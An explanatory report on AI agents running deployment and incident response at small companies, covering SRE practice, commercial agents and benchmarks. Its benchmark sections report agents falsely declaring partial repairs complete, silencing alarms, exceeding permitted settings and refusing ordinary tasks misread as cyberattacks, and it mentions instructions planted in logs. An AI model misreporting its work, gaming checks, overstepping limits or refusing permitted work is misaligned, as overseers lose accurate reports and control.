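# AI-managed deployment and monitoring: whether startups can run without operations staff, and the safeguards required

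## What would an AI have to take over from operations staff?

Operations staff keep software running after developers have written it. They release new versions, watch the live system and repair it when it fails. Their job titles include systems administrator, DevOps engineer and site reliability engineer (SRE). AI agents are language models that pursue a goal by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. They now do parts of this work, and some vendors and founders expect them to do all of it at small companies. In such an AI-managed stack, agents would choose and carry out operational actions, from releasing a new version to restarting a failed server.

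Whether a startup could run without operations staff depends partly on how good the AI agents are and partly on what the job involves. Much of the work is invisible to anyone who hasn't done it.

### One change, from commit to review

A hypothetical company of five sells event tickets online. Two developers and a technical founder write the code, a designer draws the pages, and one colleague handles sales and customer questions. Nobody has an operations title. The company rents its servers from a cloud provider. A tool creates the machines, networks and permissions from text files the founder wrote, a practice called infrastructure as code.

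On Monday one of the developers speeds up the payment program by having it keep recent results in memory, and commits the change to the code's shared history. A hosted build service packages the program and runs the automated tests. The founder set up this service and fixes it when it breaks. The second developer reads the change and approves it. The first developer then presses the release button, and the new version goes to production, the live system and data that customers use.

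From then on, software monitors the running system. The system emits telemetry, which includes metrics such as memory use, logs of individual events, and traces that follow one request through every component it touches. A monitoring service, also rented, compares these with limits the developers chose. Google's *Introduction* to its book on site reliability engineering lists only three valid outputs from monitoring: an alert when a person must act at once, a ticket when a person must act within days, and a log that nobody reads unless something else prompts them to.

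*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that fits this release. The store of recent results has no size limit. Memory fills, the program keeps pausing to free some of it, and payments slow down. The checkout page then retries them, which adds traffic and slows everything further. At two in the morning the delay crosses a limit and an alert wakes the founder, who is on call this week and so must be reachable at any hour. The company now has an incident, which is a period when a service fails to meet the standard set for it or is about to.

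She opens the runbook, the written steps for handling a known fault. Google found that responders with such instructions restored service about three times as fast as those who improvised. She tries the restart it lists, which helps until the memory fills again. She then compares the start of the slowdown with the release history, suspects Monday's change, and returns production to the previous version. This is a mitigation, which stops the harm to customers but leaves the defect in the code. As Zhao and colleagues note, recovery is complete only once response times and backed-up work have returned to an acceptable level, so she stays awake to check.

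In the morning, the sales colleague answers the customers whose payments failed, whoever wrote the change fixes it, and the three coders write a postmortem, a review of what happened and how to prevent a repeat. Google's *Being On-Call* puts the average work per incident at six hours, including the postmortem and permanent fixes.

Ordinary software already handles the packaging, the tests and most of the monitoring in this story. People read the change, decided to release it, worked out the cause of the problem, chose a remedy and confirmed that it had worked. An agent would have to take over those steps. Splitting them between a release agent and a repair agent would be awkward, since Google attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system.

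### How much failure a service may have

The alert at two in the morning requires a threshold for how slow is too slow. Engineers set it with a service-level objective (SLO), a target for how reliably a service must work, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding. The error budget is the amount of failure the target allows. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9% target allows 43.2 minutes of complete downtime. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016), the book that contains both Google chapters, lists the monthly allowance for other targets as 7.2 hours at 99% and 4.32 minutes at 99.99%.

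A team can also measure its error budget in failed requests. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a service with the same 99.9% target that receives a million requests in four weeks and may fail 1,000 of them. The policy requires a team that has exceeded its budget to stop all releases except top-priority and security fixes. It also requires a postmortem for any incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget, which is less than nine minutes for the ticket company.

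An agent could do this accounting and block releases when the budget runs out, but Google treats the size of the budget as a product question, which depends on how much unreliability customers will tolerate and what alternatives they have. Google's *SRE Team Lifecycles* recommends SLOs and error budgets even to organisations with no SREs, provided the company's leaders agree to abide by them.

The budget also determines how quickly somebody has to respond. Google gives 5 minutes as a typical figure for customer-facing services and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. Round-the-clock cover from one site takes at least eight engineers if a primary and a backup are always on duty and nobody is on call for more than a quarter of the time. The ticket company has five employees. Its three coders take turns on call without a backup, so each is on call every third week.

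Google's *On-Call* notes that some teams can do without an on-call rotation, depending on how critical their systems are. A small company can therefore reduce night work by setting a lower availability target, but only to a limited extent. Even at 99%, an outage that lasts from midnight to eight in the morning exceeds the 7.2 hours of downtime allowed in a 30-day month.

### The work that sets off no alarm

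Much operations work never produces an alert. *Cloud Programming Simplified* (Jonas, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) lists eight tasks for anyone who rents machines in the cloud: keeping spare copies of the service, placing copies in other regions, spreading traffic among them, adding and removing machines as load changes, monitoring, logging, installing upgrades and security patches, and moving to new machine types as they become available. Each task can involve its own procedure. Adding machines, for example, takes another eight steps, from establishing that they are needed to sending them test traffic.

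Capacity planning also requires information that isn't in the telemetry. Google distinguishes a service's gradual growth from the jumps that follow a product launch or marketing campaign. If tickets for a popular band go on sale on Friday, the sales team knows days before the extra traffic appears in the metrics. Spare capacity costs money, so whoever plans it usually monitors the cloud bill too.

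Somebody must decide which people and programs may read customer data or alter servers, and withdraw those rights when a colleague leaves. They must also make backups and periodically test that they can be restored. If a password leaks, they must block further access, find out what an intruder read and tell the people affected. Customers also want news during an outage. The note-taking company Evernote, whose small team Google describes, brings in an incident manager, a note-taker and a communications lead for its most severe incidents. At the ticket company, the founder would fill the first two roles and the sales colleague the third.

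Neglect of these duties can go unnoticed for months. In the same chapter, failing backups of a database for a service that has not yet launched count as a ticket for working hours. That is sensible, but busy teams tend to postpone such tickets. An agent that starts work only when an alert arrives would never do most of these tasks, so someone would have to schedule them or build an agent that looks for them.

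### From managed hosting to "NoOps" and serverless

Companies have been handing off operations work for decades. Previously, developers wrote the software and a separate team of administrators ran it, and that team grew with the traffic. Shared web hosting, popular in the 1990s, meant customers no longer had to manage the machines. They uploaded scripts in languages such as Perl or PHP, and the host ran them on request. Google's App Engine and the company Heroku later offered managed platforms for whole applications, known as platform as a service.

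According to Jonas and colleagues, the market at first preferred Amazon's EC2, which rents out plain virtual machines, because customers wanted the same environment they had on their own computers. With EC2, customers no longer had to buy and house hardware, but they still had to handle the eight tasks, so developers either worked with administrators or became administrators themselves.

The word "NoOps" dates from this period. In Forrester's *I Don't Want DevOps. I Want NoOps* (2011), the analyst Mike Gualtieri called DevOps, the effort to get developers and operations staff to work together, a step backward. He wanted cloud platforms good enough that developers would "never have to speak with an operations professional again". Operations staff would still run the infrastructure and supply developers with release tools. Glenn O'Donnell, co-author of a follow-up Forrester report, expected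 some operations jobs to disappear and others to move closer to the business, according to TechTarget.

InfoQ's *NoOps* (2012) reported a bolder forecast from a vendor, Lucas Carlson, the head of the platform company AppFog. He predicted that startup developers who then spent 40% of their time on operations would spend 5% in 2013. Carlson sold the product that was supposed to bring this about, and his prediction had no measurement behind it.

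*Ops, DevOps and PaaS (NoOps) at Netflix* (Cockcroft, 2012) describes how several hundred Netflix developers deployed their own code through a web portal, tried it on one machine first, and switched back within seconds if it caused problems. They no longer filed tickets or sat in capacity meetings, which removed much of the waiting and paperwork, but they now took turns answering alerts, including at night. Netflix still had a handful of engineers maintaining the build tools, a reliability team coordinating the response to large outages, and three more engineers looking after about 600 database machines. Amazon ran the data centres.

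Netflix even took back some database work that it had handed to Amazon. It had first rented Amazon's database service to avoid building a team of database experts, but it found no practical way to make incremental backups of the data and moved to a database that it had to staff itself.

Critics objected mostly to the name "NoOps". John Allspaw, who ran operations at the marketplace Etsy, argued that a developer who releases cautiously, reads the metrics and shifts the traffic is doing operations, whatever their job title. Mark Imbriaco of LivingSocial asked how anyone could trust a platform vendor that promoted NoOps to operate its own platform. Cockcroft later added a note to the post suggesting "PaaS" as the label for now. The two sides largely agreed on the facts, including that the tasks still existed.

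Serverless platforms went further. With AWS Lambda, introduced in 2015, a customer supplies a piece of code and names the event that should start it. The provider chooses the machine, scales it, patches it and handles hardware failures. Majors (2016), who had helped to run the app platform Parse, listed what the customer must still handle: the security model, storage design, slow queries, how rented services interact, and debugging without being able to log in to the machine. When the provider fails, the customer's users still hold the customer responsible. Majors made an exception for early-stage startups, arguing that they should put speed of development ahead of reliability. A companion post by Majors (2016) defines operations as the skills, habits and values by which a whole company ships and maintains its software, so no company can be without it.

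By 2017 Forrester itself considered NoOps "ultimately unlikely", arguing that the interesting part of operations lies at the edge of what anyone can predict. Hosting, cloud platforms and serverless computing had all automated the predictable part. Vendors intend AI agents to diagnose problems and choose remedies, tasks that every earlier round of automation had left to people.

### Google's levels of autonomy

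*AI in SRE*, a paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on Google's practice, uses a scale from L0 to L4 to grade how much of that work an agent does.

| Level | The system | People |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Supplies tools only | Do everything |
| L1, assisted | Monitors, investigates and suggests | Approve and carry out every action |
| L2, partial | Also carries out actions | Approve each plan beforehand |
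| L3, high | Acts without approval in specific, bounded situations | Handle anything new or needing several steps |
| L4, full | Handles whole incidents, and tries another remedy if one fails | Have no step within the incident |

In the paper's text, people do every activity at L0, but in its chart monitoring is already automated. The chart describes the ticket company better.

Each kind of action has its own level, so one company can operate at several. Google's incident agent works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. Most systems in published research operate at lower levels. Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only advised people, six could investigate but not make changes, and two could make changes within tight restrictions. The scale also covers only incidents, so an agent could reach L4 without ever checking a cloud bill or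 revoking a former employee's access.

### Three meanings of "without operations staff"

People who say a startup can run without operations staff may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often presented as if it supported another.

The ticket company already runs without a dedicated operations employee, and it does so without AI. Its developers and vendors share the work. When a founder reports running a product without an operations hire, that shows other people can fit the work into their weeks, but it isn't evidence that AI agents can do it.

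**No human on call** means that nobody at the company has to respond to alerts, even at night. A company can do this by accepting long outages, as many with early products do. If it wants to meet a 99.9% uptime target, it needs a system that can also handle faults nobody foresaw. An L3 system isn't enough, because it hands novel situations to a person, so someone must still be on call. The cloud provider's engineers remain on call either way.

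**No human oversight at all** would mean that nobody sets the reliability target, decides what the agent may touch, reads its record or can stop it. Even Google's L4 is far from this. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect engineers to write the limits on what agents do and review their performance, and Google's design includes an emergency control that halts every agent action in progress.

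## How does an AI agent deploy and repair a running service?

An operations agent uses the same tools as an engineer: log and metric searches, the release history, and commands that change the live system. The model requests each tool call, and ordinary software runs it. Many connections between models and tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for linking models to outside systems.

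Birol Yildiz, whose company iLert sells such an agent, distinguishes agents from workflows in SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE*. A workflow follows predefined steps, like a scripted runbook that restarts a server when its memory fills, so it only helps with foreseen faults. An agent chooses its own steps and can investigate a fault that no runbook covers. The early version of iLert's agent had more than a thousand lines of instructions on how to investigate. The company now mainly tells the model what to find out and leaves most of the method to it.

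### A fault that appears four hours late

Suppose the ticket company's checkout program keeps a pool of open database connections, because opening a new one for every customer would be slow. Each request borrows a connection for 0.2 seconds, so one connection can serve five requests a second and a pool of 50 can serve 250.

At 14:00 on Friday a developer releases a change that cuts the pool from 50 connections to 5. Capacity falls to 25 requests a second, but only 10 a second are arriving, so customers notice nothing. At 17:50 the designer's new seat map goes live. At 18:00 tickets for a popular band go on sale, and checkout traffic jumps to 40 requests a second.

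The program now falls behind by 15 requests every second. After about 17 seconds, 250 requests are waiting. A new request would then wait ten seconds for a connection, the point at which the checkout page times out and shows an error. An alert goes off soon afterwards. The agent has to trace the problem to the 14:00 release, even though the seat map and the sale both came much closer to the alert.

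### Gathering the evidence

Google splits the work between two systems. AI Alert, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe, intercepts an alert before it reaches a person and typically has about two minutes to collect background. It simultaneously searches monitoring data, logs, the record of production changes and maps of service dependencies. It then attaches its findings to the alert, including related anomalies, recent releases, similar past incidents and possible causes, with links to the original data. Because AI Alert is read-only, a mistake can mislead whoever responds but can't damage the service.

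iLert aims to finish its whole analysis in four minutes. Yildiz derived the figure from the company's more demanding customers, who acknowledge an alert within two minutes and need about two more to get to a laptop at three in the morning. Some analyses take ten.

At the ticket company, an agent would learn that timeouts began at 18:00, when traffic quadrupled, and that new versions went live at 14:00 and 17:50. It would also see that the database's processor is nearly idle, that queries run at their usual speed, and that the number of connections in use has stayed at five since the sale began.

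An investigation can go wrong before the model starts reasoning if the agent lacks the right data. If it searches only the last hour of changes, it may miss the 14:00 release. If the checkout program doesn't report how many requests are waiting for a connection, the agent sees slow checkouts and a healthy database but no evidence linking them.

Stored knowledge can mislead the agent too. When first set up, iLert's agent explores a customer's systems and works out which services depend on each other. It also keeps plain-text notes on local quirks, such as a service that sometimes crashes at midnight when scheduled jobs run. A note that checkout always slows down during big sales would lead the ticket company's agent towards the wrong explanation. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that attackers may also plant instructions for the agent in logs or other data it reads.

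All of this depends on an alert going off. Google has a system called Detectr for faults that don't show up in any metric. It groups complaints from social media, support requests and forums into possible outages and reports them to the responsible team.

### Testing the explanations

Unlike the first, Google's second system, AI Operator, can act. It runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how Google's engineers handled similar incidents, and it can start more agents for deeper analysis. Its designers keep the text in each step to a minimum because a model can lose track or make things up over a long investigation. The on-call engineer can watch the reasoning, comment on any step and redirect it.

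AWS designed its agent to develop several explanations at once and challenge each of them, because human investigators often form a theory, find one piece of supporting evidence and stop looking. For the ticket company, that means working out what each explanation predicts and comparing that prediction with the telemetry.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the telemetry shows |
|---|---|---|
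| The new seat map slows checkout | Requests spend the extra time in seat-map code | They spend it waiting for a connection |
| The sale overloads the database | A busy processor and slow queries | An idle processor and normal queries |
| The payment company is slow | Long waits for its replies | Replies at the usual speed |
| The pool is too small | Every connection in use and a growing queue | All five in use and a growing queue |

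The last explanation also fits the load, since 40 requests a second, each taking 0.2 seconds, need eight connections on average. If an earlier sale brought the same traffic without any timeouts, that would strengthen the case.

The extra traffic from the sale triggered the timeouts, but the program would have had capacity to spare without the 14:00 release. An agent that went by timing alone would blame the seat map, because it was the last thing to change before the sale. Blaming the sale would also be a mistake, though a less obvious one.

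In a similar case demonstrated by AWS, the agent starts from an alarm about server errors and tests hypotheses until it finds that newly released code is exceeding the database's write capacity. It identifies the faulty change in four minutes, then suggests either reversing the release or buying more capacity.

An agent can find the relevant evidence and still recommend the wrong fix. *AWS just shipped an AI on-call engineer. We tested it*, from the newsletter AWS Fundamentals, describes a trial of the same product on a program with the wrong table name in its settings. The program's permissions covered the correct table, so every request failed with an access error. The agent found both settings and the change that introduced them, then recommended changing the permissions to match the wrong name. Requests would still have failed, with a different error, because no table by that name existed.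 In another test, the agent correctly identified a missing permission and the release that caused the problem.

The agent had two settings that disagreed and no record of which one the developer intended. The cut in the connection pool from 50 to 5 raises the same problem. The developer may have typed 5 by mistake or meant the setting for a test copy. The cut could also be deliberate, for instance because the database accepts a limited number of connections and a new reporting program needs most of them. In that case, raising the pool back to 50 would fix checkout but break the reports. Telemetry doesn't show what the developer intended, but the note attached to the change or a message to the developer might.

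### Choosing a repair and checking that it worked

Once AI Operator settles on a cause, it selects a mitigation. It carries this out on its own in minor incidents, but an engineer must first approve critical operations. Google wants agents to handle routine, predictable problems alone, such as a local capacity shortage or a known type of temporary failure. AI Operator sends each request through a separate safety program, which can require human approval. If AI Operator can't find the cause, or the situation falls outside its limits, it calls a person at once and hands over the full history of its investigation.

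By that standard, changing the checkout service's database settings during a sale would probably need approval. The agent could prepare the repair within minutes, but the founder would still have to answer her phone to approve the change.

Returning to the version from before 14:00 would restore the pool, but it would also remove the seat map and any fixes released that afternoon. Google calls this the Intervening Pull Request Problem (a pull request is a proposed code change) and expects it to grow as AI increases the number of releases. Setting the pool back to 50 is a smaller change that keeps the seat map and the fixes. The risk of a repair also depends on timing. AWS gives the example of an agent that doubles a service's memory after repeated restarts, which is reasonable during a quiet period but risky when a new version is halfway through its release.

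After acting, AI Operator waits for a set period. If the alert has cleared, it stops. Otherwise it investigates again and forms a new plan. An agent that had wrongly removed the seat map could therefore try again, but sales would keep failing for several more minutes.

Wrong repairs that appear to work are harder to catch. Restarting the checkout program would empty the queue, and requests would succeed for about 17 seconds, so a check made in that time would find a healthy service. Adding a second server would help for much longer, because it would open its own pool of five connections, raising total capacity to 50 requests a second and clearing the alert. The agent would stop there and record the sale as the cause. The company would keep paying for a server it doesn't need, and a larger sale would bring the timeouts back.

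A cleared alert is thus evidence that customers can buy tickets again, but only weak evidence that the diagnosis was right. Vendors also have trouble measuring whether diagnoses are right. According to Yildiz, iLert knows exactly how long each analysis takes but can measure its accuracy less precisely, because that depends on customers clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and they don't.

### Agents that review, release and rewrite code

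Stopping the pool change before its release would have been better than any repair. Google engineers Malesevic and Heiser, in a shorter account of the company's approach, see no need to replace ordinary automation that already works. On that view, the ticket company would keep its build service and use agents for the surrounding decisions that need judgement.

The AWS agent reviews proposed changes against the production system. It checks whether existing metrics and alarms cover the change, whether permissions allow it to work, whether data still flows where it should, and which code elsewhere depends on it. A company can choose a quick analysis for early drafts and add tests in a separate environment for code that is about to be merged. For example, if a change limited a service to five connections, a routine test with one simulated customer would pass, but a review with access to production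 data could flag the limit because the last big sale kept eight connections busy.

In another AWS example, a change to payment authorisation affects three other services and has no rollback mechanism. The agent recommends a feature flag (a switch that turns new code on or off without another release) and proposes the flag's settings and a gradual rollout.

These features are new, and vendors sometimes withdraw them. In August, The CODEW's *DevOps Watch* (2026) reported that AWS's agent could now write release tests. AWS's *Document history* shows that the company added a notice on November 17 that release testing would end on December 1. The agent's code review feature was still in preview. A startup that relied on the tests for its releases had two weeks to find a substitute.

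Agents can also change the pipeline. After repeated failed releases, AWS's operations agent may recommend automatic rollback, and it can write a specification for a separate coding agent to implement. AWS also describes failures in infrastructure code, where a change to one set of files in Terraform, an infrastructure-as-code tool, silently breaks an application that depends on another set. The operations agent traces the fault across both sets, and Kiro, AWS's coding agent, writes the fix.

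The same handover works for ordinary code once the immediate harm is over. A coding agent receives the findings from the investigation and writes a permanent fix. Google also wants agents to write such patches during an incident, so that a team can repair the current version instead of rolling back to an old one, which it calls fix-forward.

An agent that misunderstands a program can write a faulty patch and a test that the patch passes. For example, if it wrongly assumes that five connections are intended, it may write a test that requires five. Google therefore keeps the agent that writes code strictly separate from the agent that defines the tests or reviews the result. In an AWS walkthrough for financial companies, agents help write, review, security-check, release and monitor every change, and people give approval along the way.

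### What a startup can buy or assemble in late 2026

AI Operator is internal to Google, so startups can't use it. The commercial products investigate problems in broadly similar ways and differ more in which changes they are allowed to make without human approval.

| Option | What it may change without approval | What needs approval or stays blocked |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Ops Agent | No cloud resources | Every change needs approval; deletions stay blocked |
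| Azure SRE Agent | In one mode, whatever its assigned role permits | In the other mode, each action needs approval; deletions stay blocked in both |
| NeuBird Incident Command | Whatever the customer's policies permit | Whatever the customer's policies reserve for people |
| Coding agent with cloud access | Potentially anything its credentials permit | Whatever the company sets up itself |

**AWS Ops Agent**, called DevOps Agent until recently, could at first open tickets and support cases but couldn't alter a customer's systems. On August 25, 2026, AWS documented "directed actions", which let the agent make changes at an operator's request. In November AWS added guidance on a wider range of actions in outside tools such as GitHub and GitLab. On December 2 it published instructions for repair plans that run one stage at a time and that an operator can stop or roll back.

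The agent cannot make changes until a customer enables them and registers a role, which is a set of permissions for the agent. For each change it proposes, the agent specifies the exact operation, the resource affected and the steps to reverse it. According to AWS's documentation, the agent then pauses until a person approves or rejects the request.

Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the feature three days after its release. The role that AWS supplies covers nearly everything except identity, credential and account management. But for each approved action, the agent receives only temporary credentials for that operation, which must be on a list that AWS maintains. Even with approval, the agent refuses to delete resources, change the boundaries on its own permissions or pass a role to another service.

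Takayama then broke a demonstration system in two ways. The first repair, restoring a firewall rule, failed because the operation wasn't on the list. The second, adding a missing network route, ran after one click and brought the application back. Likewise, the agent could repair the ticket company's pool only if AWS supports changing the setting where the company keeps it.

Customers can also schedule the product's agents to do work that no alarm triggers, such as looking for slow database queries every day or reviewing the past 24 hours of logs.

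**Azure SRE Agent**, from Microsoft, can work with less supervision. Microsoft says it proposes a specific action, then either waits for approval or executes it immediately, depending on the run mode. What it can do depends on the role the customer assigns. Microsoft says that with the "Contributor" role on a group of resources, it can manage everything in that group. It never runs delete commands, can't use the commands for Azure's store of passwords and keys, and doesn't change any resource the customer has locked as read-only.

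If the ticket company had given the agent that role and let it act immediately, the agent could have restored the pool while the founder was at dinner. It could also have added the unnecessary server, or changed the permissions in the newsletter's test to match the wrong table name. Blocking deletions doesn't prevent such mistakes.

**NeuBird Incident Command** appeared at AWS's annual conference in December 2026. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports on an interview that NeuBird's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, gave there. An AI agent acts as incident commander, directing the response and bringing in people when their judgement is needed. The product combines general-purpose models with a continuously updated map of how the customer's services relate.

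Ramakrishnan also said it can find a patch for a newly disclosed security flaw, build it and help roll it out "in a matter of milliseconds to seconds", subject to the customer's approvals. Building and testing software usually takes minutes or longer, and human approval adds to that, so the figure can't describe the whole process. The customers he described receive millions of alerts a day, which a five-person company is unlikely to face.

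**Agents built into hosting platforms** have an advantage because the platform already holds much of the code, settings and release history they need. The CODEW reported in August that GitHub and GitLab, which store companies' code and run their release pipelines, were giving agents more autonomy on their platforms. The permission for a startup to watch is the one to merge, or add a change to the main version of the code, because many small companies release every merged change automatically. At such a company, an agent that is allowed to merge can change production even if it has no access to the servers.

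**General coding agents** are the do-it-yourself option. For example, AWS explains how to connect Kiro to AWS's operations agent. Kiro reads the findings of an investigation, requests and retrieves a repair plan, and applies the fix. Many coding agents ask for approval before they run a command, but users can often turn this off. The agent is then limited mainly by what its credentials permit.

At a small company, those credentials are often a developer's own and give access to almost everything. If a founder lends hers to a coding agent so that it can reset the connection pool, the agent can also delete the database. Google requires its agents to have separate identities and only the permissions a task needs. AWS's agent refuses deletion requests because AWS wants operators to perform deletions with their own credentials.

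## How well do these agents do the work?

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing agents. Researchers run a copy of an online service, break it on purpose and score the agent's response. They know the right answer because they planted the fault, whereas the cause of a real incident can stay uncertain. Repair success rates range from almost zero to nearly 80%, depending on how many things break at once and what counts as success.

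### Naming the cause

Some tests measure only diagnosis. In ITBench-AA, an agent gets a recording of an incident on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. It reads the alerts, events, traces and service map, then lists the components at fault. In one task, the front end of a demonstration service fails because a network rule blocks all its ports. Listing components that weren't at fault lowers the score.

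In late November 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* with 56.2%. Longer investigations aren't necessarily more accurate. In the launch results from May, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored only 30%, behind some models that took far fewer turns (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

ORCA-bench, which Gong and colleagues published in July 2026, has 1,079 tasks, 195 of which contain no fault. Those 195 matter because an agent that always finds a fault will eventually "repair" a healthy system. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) write in *Incident-Arena* that the weakest model on ORCA-bench invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. Zhao and colleagues add that access to the source code changed every measure in the test, so a startup should expect different results depending on whether the agent can read its code.

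An agent can also give a correct answer while understanding little about the fault. On OpenRCA 2.0, a set of 500 recorded cases, agents named the right service 76.0% of the time. The figure fell to 61.5% when they also had to give a verified path from cause to symptom, and to 20.7% when they had to find every cause. At the ticket company, an agent could name the right service by blaming the checkout program without noticing the connection pool.

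### One failure at a time

A recording can't show whether a repair would have worked, so *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 90 problems in a live Kubernetes cluster. Each problem is a single failure scenario, though some combine several faults.

The agent has 30 minutes. It first submits a written diagnosis, which another language model grades on nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault began, exactly what is wrong and how far the damage extends. The diagnosis needs seven of the nine to pass. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the grading model agreed with a human expert 95% of the time. The agent then repairs the system, and ordinary software checks that the fault is gone and the service is healthy.

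The researchers tested two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, along with Stratus, a research agent built for operations. They ran the problems in a quiet system and again with "noise", meaning brief disturbances that clear up by themselves, such as an unrelated program restarting.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, quiet / noisy | Successful repair, quiet / noisy | Both in one run, quiet / noisy |
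|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

The highest success rates were 72.6% for diagnosis and 78.5% for repair, achieved by different agents. No agent got both right in more than 60.7% of runs. Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis, because they all tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real cause but set it aside because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was investigating. A distraction like the ticket company's new seat map would mislead such an agent.

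The agents did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of failure. In a quiet system, Claude Code got both parts right 60.8% of the time on problems taken from older benchmarks, but only 28.2% of the time on 13 problems of new types. Codex fell from 57.8% to 15.4%. One new type is a retry storm, in which retries keep a service overloaded after a short burst of load has passed. Agents noticed the aggressive retry settings but never connected them with the shortage of capacity that kept the storm going. Another problem imitated a failing disk. Every run of Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application, and none proposed checking the disk.

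Thirteen problems is a small sample, though. Claude Code scored higher on them with noise (48.7%) than without it (28.2%), which suggests chance plays a large part in these figures.

SREGym also shows that repair depends only loosely on diagnosis. Repairs worked in 68% to 89% of cases after a correct diagnosis, depending on the agent and the noise, and in 22% to 62% after a wrong one. Some agents succeeded despite a wrong diagnosis by matching a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy, while others saw that the failure persisted and tried something else. In R2Act, a different test that Fu and colleagues cite, 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still got an invalid repair.

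A lenient check can make repairs look better than they are. Clark and colleagues point out that in ITBench, the older benchmark behind ITBench-AA, a script that simply keeps restarting programs could pass the check on 8 of 18 repair problems. Restarting clears the alert but leaves the defect in place, as it would with the ticket company's checkout.

Scores also depend on how many attempts an agent gets, and during a live incident every failed attempt makes the outage longer. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *AOI* that their agent solved 66.3% of 86 tasks when the best of five attempts counted. A version with extra training averaged 42.9% on single attempts at 63 tasks it hadn't trained on.

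### Repairs that have to last

Incident-Arena, published in October 2026, tests newer models with stricter checks. Its 20 tasks run on three applications: a chat system modelled on Slack, an online shop and a business-management program. Simulated customers use the applications throughout. The agent has an hour, with read-only access to metrics and logs, and may make only a narrow set of changes.

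Once the agent declares the repair finished, software measures for three minutes whether requests succeed and how fast, against limits based on the healthy system. It restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to test whether the repair holds. It also checks that the agent made only permitted changes and left protected data intact. An agent that empties a queue or turns away traffic to silence an alarm fails the task.

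Ten models attempted every task three times at each of their reasoning-effort settings, for a total of 3,000 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had the best result, 64.3%, and averaged 59% over all its settings. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54%, while Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 26% each. Progress between releases is fast. Claude Opus 5 averaged 36% on the same tasks, 18 points below Opus 5.5. An attempt cost about $2.00 in model fees with Opus 5.5 and $3.28 with GPT-6 Astra, so price is unlikely to stop a startup from using the strongest models.

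Paying for more reasoning made little difference to the success rate. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, it rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, a gain small enough to be chance, while the cost per attempt more than doubled.

The agents found the fault quickly, making their first correct change at a median of 3.3 minutes. They made every change in the reference solution in 55% of attempts, but 41% of those attempts still failed.

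In about half of these, the service hadn't recovered when the agent stopped work. Sometimes a backlog was still clearing or a restart was still under way. More often the fault had left damage, such as duplicate records, that the agent also needed to clean up. Most of the rest failed because the agent kept making changes after fixing the problem. In 38 attempts it corrected the size of a connection pool and then raised it past the permitted maximum. At the ticket company, that would be like restoring the checkout pool to 50 connections and then raising it to 200, leaving too few for the reporting program.

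Agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct change passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% for those that took ten minutes or more. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents should verify the repair under load and then leave it alone. Some of the gap may arise because agents that still see errors have good reason to keep working.

Agents often don't detect their own failures, which is the most serious finding for a company that wants nobody on call. In tasks with several planted faults, they made only part of the necessary repair 595 times and reported the work complete in 549 of those cases. An agent can hand a difficult incident to a person only if it identifies the incident as difficult. A monitoring alert might still wake the founder, but she would start with a false report that the problem was over.

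Models occasionally refused a task because their safeguards misclassified it as a cyberattack. The researchers retried these tasks up to three times, which usually worked, and counted any remaining refusal as a failure. A startup would need another way to respond if its agent refused a task overnight.

These scores aren't a direct estimate of the agents' success rate at a small company. The designers picked tasks that expose weaknesses in leading models, so a normal month would probably include easier incidents. Thirteen of the 20 tasks use the chat system, which has 45 services, far more than the ticket company is likely to run. But the agents had well-organised metrics and logs, which many startups lack. With only 20 tasks, the margins of error are wide, and a larger test could reverse the order of GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5.

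DBA-Bench, another test from July 2026, is one of the few benchmarks that include people for comparison. Fu and colleagues report that human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its scenarios, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. Those administrators are specialists, whereas the ticket company's alternative to an agent is a tired developer, and nobody has measured how often that developer would succeed.

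### Sixty faults in an hour

In SREGym and Incident-Arena, the agent is told that something is wrong and works on one task. In a live service, problems arrive unannounced, overlap, and keep harming customers while the agent investigates. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of three demonstration applications and introduced about sixty faults over an hour, at a rising rate. On average, about six faults were active at once, with a peak of 10 or 11.

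Some faults are code changes that pass the service's tests but fail in use. Others are wrong settings, broken network connections or machines that have run out of resources. Every two minutes, the benchmark starts the agent with the full history of alerts and the agent's saved notes, then stops it after 110 seconds. The benchmark removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, so the agent has roughly two to six turns to deal with it.

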